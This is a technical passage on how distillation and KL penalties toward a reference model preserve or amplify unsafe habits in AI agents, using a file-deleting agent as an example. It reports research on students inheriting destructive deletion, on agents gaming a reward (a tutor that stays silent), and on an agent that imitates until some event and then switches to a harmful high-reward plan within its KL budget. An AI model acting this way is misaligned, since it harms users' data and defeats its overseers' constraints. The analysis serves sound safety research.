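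To check for a broad tendency, such as deleting things whenever a task is ambiguous, the developer should test the teacher itself. The developer can start with the teacher's unfiltered work. Across the three runs, the filter discarded 39 to 84 percent of the plans that Dang's teacher wrote for harmless jobs, but less than 1 percent of the control teachers' plans. The developer should also give the teacher ambiguous tasks, where deletion is possible but not required. To pass, the teacher would need the 81 clean results calculated earlier, or about 755 if the loss is 100.

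This test is still necessary if the teacher loses its permission to delete. Removing that permission would make the teacher a safer adviser while the agent is working, but Dang's students became destructive from training on plans that contained no deletions. If the teacher fails the test, the developer should get as much of the training data as possible from another model. When Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the ordinary model's, the student avoided more harm without a significant loss of accuracy. For the file agent, an ordinary model could demonstrate the backups and reports, and the doubtful teacher would demonstrate only the skills that no safer model has.

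The developer should then test each student separately, because the seed matters so much, and use the prompts that the student will receive in use. Explicitly forbidding destructive actions also helps. In nearly every configuration that Dang and colleagues tested, students acted destructively on no more than 3 percent of tasks that forbade it, although one reached 14 percent. For a loss of 100, even 3 percent is more than seven times the file agent's limit, so a student of a doubtful teacher should not have permission to delete anything.

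## Staying close to a flawed reference model

After distillation, developers often train the student further with reinforcement learning and use its starting version as the reference model. Any bad habits the student picked up from the teacher are then part of the reference, and the KL penalty affects how many of them remain.

### What the penalty preserves

Training with the penalty maximises

Σ π(a|s)r(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

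where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as the reference tilted towards high reward. Dividing the probability of a bad act by that of a good one removes Z:

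new odds of the bad act = reference odds × exp[(r_bad − r_good)/β].

Suppose the reference acts unsafely 1 percent of the time, so the odds of an unsafe action are 1 to 99. The table shows how often the best policy acts unsafely.

| Reward for the bad act | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the good act | 1% | 1% |
| Lower by 1 | 0.37% | 0.00005% |
| Higher by 1 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

A strong penalty for departing from the reference model limits the damage from a faulty reward, but it also preserves some of the reference's unsafe behavior. Suppose the reference model takes a harmful action 1 percent of the time. If the reward is the same for the harmful action as for safe ones, the new policy keeps that rate. If the reward is lower for the harmful action, more than a third of the behavior remains under a strong penalty, and almost none under a weak one. If a faulty reward is higher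 for the harmful action, the rate rises to 2.7 percent under the strong penalty and above 99 percent under the weak one.

Only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters. If the reward is 1 for a good file task and −100 for a bad deletion, even β = 10 reduces the 1 percent chance of a bad deletion to less than one in a million. But that is the rate under the best possible policy, which training may not reach. If the reference makes one kind of bad deletion once in a million tasks, the agent may finish training without ever making one, in which case the −100 never affects it.

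### Rewards that have nothing to do with safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied models rewarded for correct mathematics or working code. They proved that if success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, the best policy is exactly as safe as the reference.

They then gave models five sets of harmful requests before and after training. On average across all the comparisons, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

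| Starting model and training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 63% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned as OpenThinker | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned as s1.1 | 10% | 50% |

On average, reinforcement learning changed safety much less than fine-tuning did, but the two safest starting models gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning. The mathematics model started out unsafe and mostly stayed that way. Other research groups produced the two fine-tuned models with their own data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

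The KL penalty may also have done little to keep the models near their starting points. Cho and colleagues list a penalty weight (β) of 0.0001 for training their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. Even at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds of an act by 22,026 in the best policy. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, which may have limited the models' drift more than the penalty did.

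A file agent that earns rewards for freeing disk space does not meet the independence condition, because deletion both frees space and causes the harm. For such cases, Cho and colleagues proved that the change in safety is at most

√[Σ π*(a|s)²/π_ref(a|s) − 1].

When unsafe acts rise from 1 to 99.6 percent, this limit is 9.9. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the limit offers no protection in this case, where protection is most needed.

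### Limiting every action

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a KL limit while making one act far more likely. Under a limit of b nats (the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms), the policy can always take an act that the reference model takes with probability at least e^(−b). For example, a limit of about 4.6 nats lets the policy always take an act that the reference takes 1 percent of the time.

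Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If harm is never scored below zero, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

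Suppose the base policy acts unsafely 1 percent of the time and a faulty utility function ranks the unsafe act highest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer acts unsafely 10 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could act unsafely 64 percent of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move ahead. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the flawed reward did badly by the true measure, and quantilizers did better. But only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of the human players; in the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse.

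The limit weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Over ten independent tasks, the base policy above has a 10 percent chance of at least one unsafe act, while the quantilizer has a 65 percent chance. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Quantilizers also need a base policy that is already safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The teacher in the earlier example deletes 20 percent of old logs. If deletion ranks highest, the top tenth of its actions are all deletions, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would delete every log. A larger q would keep more of the teacher's safe actions but lose more of the benefit of choosing high-ranked ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that optimising less hard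 would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### Close to the imitator, far from the teacher

Developers often trust how certain people behave, but the only reference they have is a model that imitates those people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that keeping an agent close to the imitator does not keep it close to the people being imitated.

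KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitator makes KL(teacher ‖ imitator) small, and the guarantee for behaviour cloning in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) covers this direction. The penalty then limits KL(agent ‖ imitator). Neither limits KL(agent ‖ teacher), the divergence that matters for safety.

Suppose a teacher never deletes files and its imitator deletes them 1 percent of the time. KL(teacher ‖ imitator) is only 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the teacher. A faulty reward can then raise the agent's deletion rate from 1 percent to above 99 percent, as in the earlier table.

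Cohen and colleagues proved that new situations remain a problem for the imitator, even though more training data should make it more accurate. Their imitator gives every computer program that could predict the teacher a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose we take any program that predicts the teacher well and add an instruction to switch to a plan for very high reward once some event happens. Until the event happens, the altered program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so past data cannot lower its weight relative to the original's. The imitator gives it less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction adds Δ bits, its weight must be at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

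The same is true of every program, so the imitator gives the high-reward plan at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight after the event. An agent that follows the plan therefore has a divergence of at most Δ log 2 from the imitator. With Δ = 100, this bound is 69 nats, whether the plan takes ten actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action.

Δ depends on how hard it is to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward the plan should reach. The event can be as simple as the arrival of a certain date. An agent could imitate until then without using any of its KL budget, then use the budget to switch to the plan. More training data rules out events that have already happened, but some simple ones always remain. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function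 that grows without limit.

The theorem matters only if very high reward requires harmful behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. It also describes an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues argue that it still gives reason to worry about real systems as they predict more carefully and allow for more possibilities.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could, 10 percent of the time, do something that a perfectly trusted reference never does. A finite KL limit rules this out, provided the reference gives the act exactly zero probability.

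### A tutor that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Their agent wrote a tutor's side of a conversation. Mixtral wrote the pupil's side and also served as the reference model. The agent earned up to 1 point for each of the pupil's replies, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was.

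The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. It either stopped the agent from learning or became too weak once the agent found a way to earn high rewards. So they gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and each of its empty replies earned the agent 0.5 points for being neutral. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

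GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a pattern that appears in only one in 22,026 of the reference model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human tutors are repeatedly silent in even that large a share of conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

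The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were about as common as before, and with 20 nats they were more common. Developers who monitor only the average per token could miss such a change, so Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total divergence.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple patterns its reference doesn't rule out. It did not test whether agents wait for new events, or whether the simplest patterns earn the most reward. Each budget had only three usable runs, and the silent tutor was unhelpful but not dangerous.

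### A reference that can ask for help

The proposed remedy is to use the asking imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021 as the reference. As long as the true model of the teacher stays among its leading ones, it never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does. Therefore,

KL(agent ‖ asking imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ teacher),

and any limit on the first also limits the second. If the teacher would never delete a file, the agent cannot delete one either without exceeding its budget.

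The method requires the agent to sometimes ask for help instead of acting, and it might rule out good solutions that no person would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because nobody knows how to efficiently approximate the imitator it needs for a large model. With a partly unsafe teacher, the method would remove only the errors that imitation adds. If the teacher deletes wrongly 1 percent of the time, a budget of 4.6 nats could still let the agent do so every time.

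### References that are too certain

A behaviour clone can have the opposite fault and be too certain in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous numbers, such as how far to turn a joint. For each situation, the clone predicts a mean action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀, which measures how much the action may vary. Away from the demonstrations, σ₀ should be large because the clone has little data on what the teacher would do, but it often shrank towards zero.

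If the new policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the clone is

log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5. If σ₀ is 0.5, the divergence is 1.6. If σ₀ is 0.01, it is about 1,300, and the penalty's pull towards the clone's mean is 2,500 times as strong. The clone's mean may be little more than a guess here, but the penalty still overwhelms the reward. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies.

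Setting a minimum for σ₀ prevents huge values but still pulls the robot towards bad guesses. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. With this reference model, their robots learned substantially better than those using the leading earlier methods on a range of walking and hand-control tasks.

This remedy makes the reference more uncertain, which gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar situations. That freedom is useful if the reward is accurate there, but unsafe if the reward is faulty, as Cohen and colleagues warn. An agent that can ask for help has a better option, which is to stop when the reference is uncertain.

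### Loosening or removing the penalty

Developers can also change β during training. Kickstarting lowers the teacher's influence on a schedule, and other methods adjust it according to how far the policy has moved. For example, *PowerGenie* (2026), which trained a model to design electrical power converters, used the rule

β(next) = β exp[α(KL − target)],

where α sets how quickly β changes. With α = 0.1, a divergence of 12 nats and a target of 10, β rises by 22 percent. This controls how far the policy moves but not what it changes. A target of 10 nats leaves enough room to remove every bad deletion, and also enough to make a 1 percent habit universal.

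Some developers remove the penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), this made little difference to a small Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training without a KL penalty collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, and errors increased as training went on. That penalty measured distance from the version of the model that had just generated the training data, not from a fixed reference, so it limited how much the model changed at a time but not how far it could eventually move.

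Whether staying close to the reference model helps also depends on the quality of the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary learned reward with one trained to avoid overrating answers. Penalizing the model for moving away from the reference greatly improved results with the ordinary reward, but the model did better without the penalty when the reward was pessimistic.

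None of these experiments measured whether a harmful habit survived. By the earlier formula, as β approaches zero, the bad act disappears if its reward is even slightly lower than the alternative's, and the model always chooses it if its reward is slightly higher. If the rewards are equal, nothing holds the rate at 1 percent once the penalty is removed. Training on other tasks could then move the rate either way, and the model might also lose safe habits that the reward does not measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns of this kind of forgetting when β is zero.

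### Moving the reference

Another approach is to keep the penalty but update the reference. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained a reference alongside the agent but hid some information from the reference, such as the agent's current goal. The reference learned what the agent usually did across goals, such as walking, and this sped up learning on some tasks. But a reference that learns from the agent can also learn its bad habits. If the agent starts deleting files in most situations, the reference can learn to delete them too.

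Developers of language models more often replace the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this periodically because the KL term had come to dominate training and the model was barely improving.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains one way that training with a fixed reference can stall. In basic policy-gradient training, an answer's current probability affects how quickly training strengthens it, so a common, fairly good answer can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one and crowd it out, even while the average reward rises. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, but that answer's probability then becomes exponentially small. Training eventually recovers, but this can take exponentially many steps.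 A KL penalty tied to the starting model does not prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect final policy is too weak to preserve the best answer's probability during training.

Resetting the reference model between rounds lets developers strongly penalize departures from it in each round and still move the trained model far from where it started. Huang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, several training methods with such resets efficiently reach nearly the best reward. If the best answer is the careful one, such as checking a folder's pointers before clearing it, resetting could protect a safe habit that ordinary training might almost lose.

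Resets also remove the fixed limit on how far the agent can move from its original behaviour. If each round reaches its best policy before the next reset, every round multiplies the odds of a bad act by exp[(r_bad − r_good)/β]. After n rounds, the result is the same as training once with β/n. Starting from 1 percent, with β = 1, the rates are:

| Rounds | Same reward | Bad act's reward lower by 1 | Bad act's reward higher by 1 |
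|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.007% | 60% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.00005% | 99.6% |

Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest model removes a bad habit that a fixed reference would preserve, provided the reward is accurate. If the reward is faulty, the model ends up changing as much as it would under a very weak penalty, even though the penalty looks strong in every round. Developers who reset the reference should therefore keep the original model, continue to measure the total change from it, and test each new model for harm before making it the reference.

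### Choosing a reference with the right habits

A reference can also be flawed because it lacks a good habit. Suppose the reward is 1 higher for backing up a file before deleting it, and β is 0.1. If the reference makes a backup 1 percent of the time, the best policy does so 99.6 percent of the time. If the reference makes a backup once in a million tasks, the best policy does so 2.2 percent of the time. Training may not reach even 2.2 percent, because the agent will rarely make a backup and receive the higher reward.

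Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that distilled models often make poor references because distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and drop rare behaviour. They recommend training a larger model towards the desired behaviour before distilling it.

They first tested this with simple statistical models whose outputs formed clusters, one of which was the target. They then used small language models from the SmolLM2 family. In one approach, they distilled a 360-million-parameter model into a 135-million-parameter one, then trained the smaller model towards a target style of text. In the other, they trained the larger model towards that style before distilling it. Training before distilling produced higher reward, came closer to the target and varied less between runs.

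The larger language model also had more capacity, so lost habits may not explain the whole difference. The researchers measured the style of the text, not its safety. Distillation may also drop rare harmful habits, which would make the student a better reference. Developers therefore need to check which habits a reference has kept.

Making the reference safer helps less if the reward is faulty. If the reward favours the bad act by 1 and β = 0.1, cutting the reference's rate of bad acts from 1 percent to 0.01 percent still leaves the best policy acting unsafely 69 percent of the time. To stay within the file agent's limit for a loss of 100, the reference would have to act unsafely no more than about once in 5.5 million tasks.

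### Leaving the reference only in dangerous situations

A single β weights the KL penalty equally in every situation, but a partly unsafe reference model needs correction only in some. After the safety training described in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the model remained close to the original on general prompts but stayed far from it on safety prompts, throughout its answers and not just in the first few words. The KL divergence shows where the training changed the model, but not whether the changes made it safer.

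The file agent could use a similar approach, with a strong penalty for routine work, to keep the teacher's good habits there, and a weak one for clear-outs. The earlier teacher acted unsafely in 30 percent of clear-outs. If the reward is 1 lower for an unsafe act, the agent still acts unsafely in 14 percent of clear-outs with β = 1, but in only 0.002 percent with β = 0.1.

However, lowering β weakens the penalty where mistakes do the most damage. If the reward is 1 higher for an unsafe clear-out than for a safe one, the agent with β = 0.1 will clear folders unsafely more than 99.9 percent of the time. Developers should test the reward on disposable copies of folders before lowering β.
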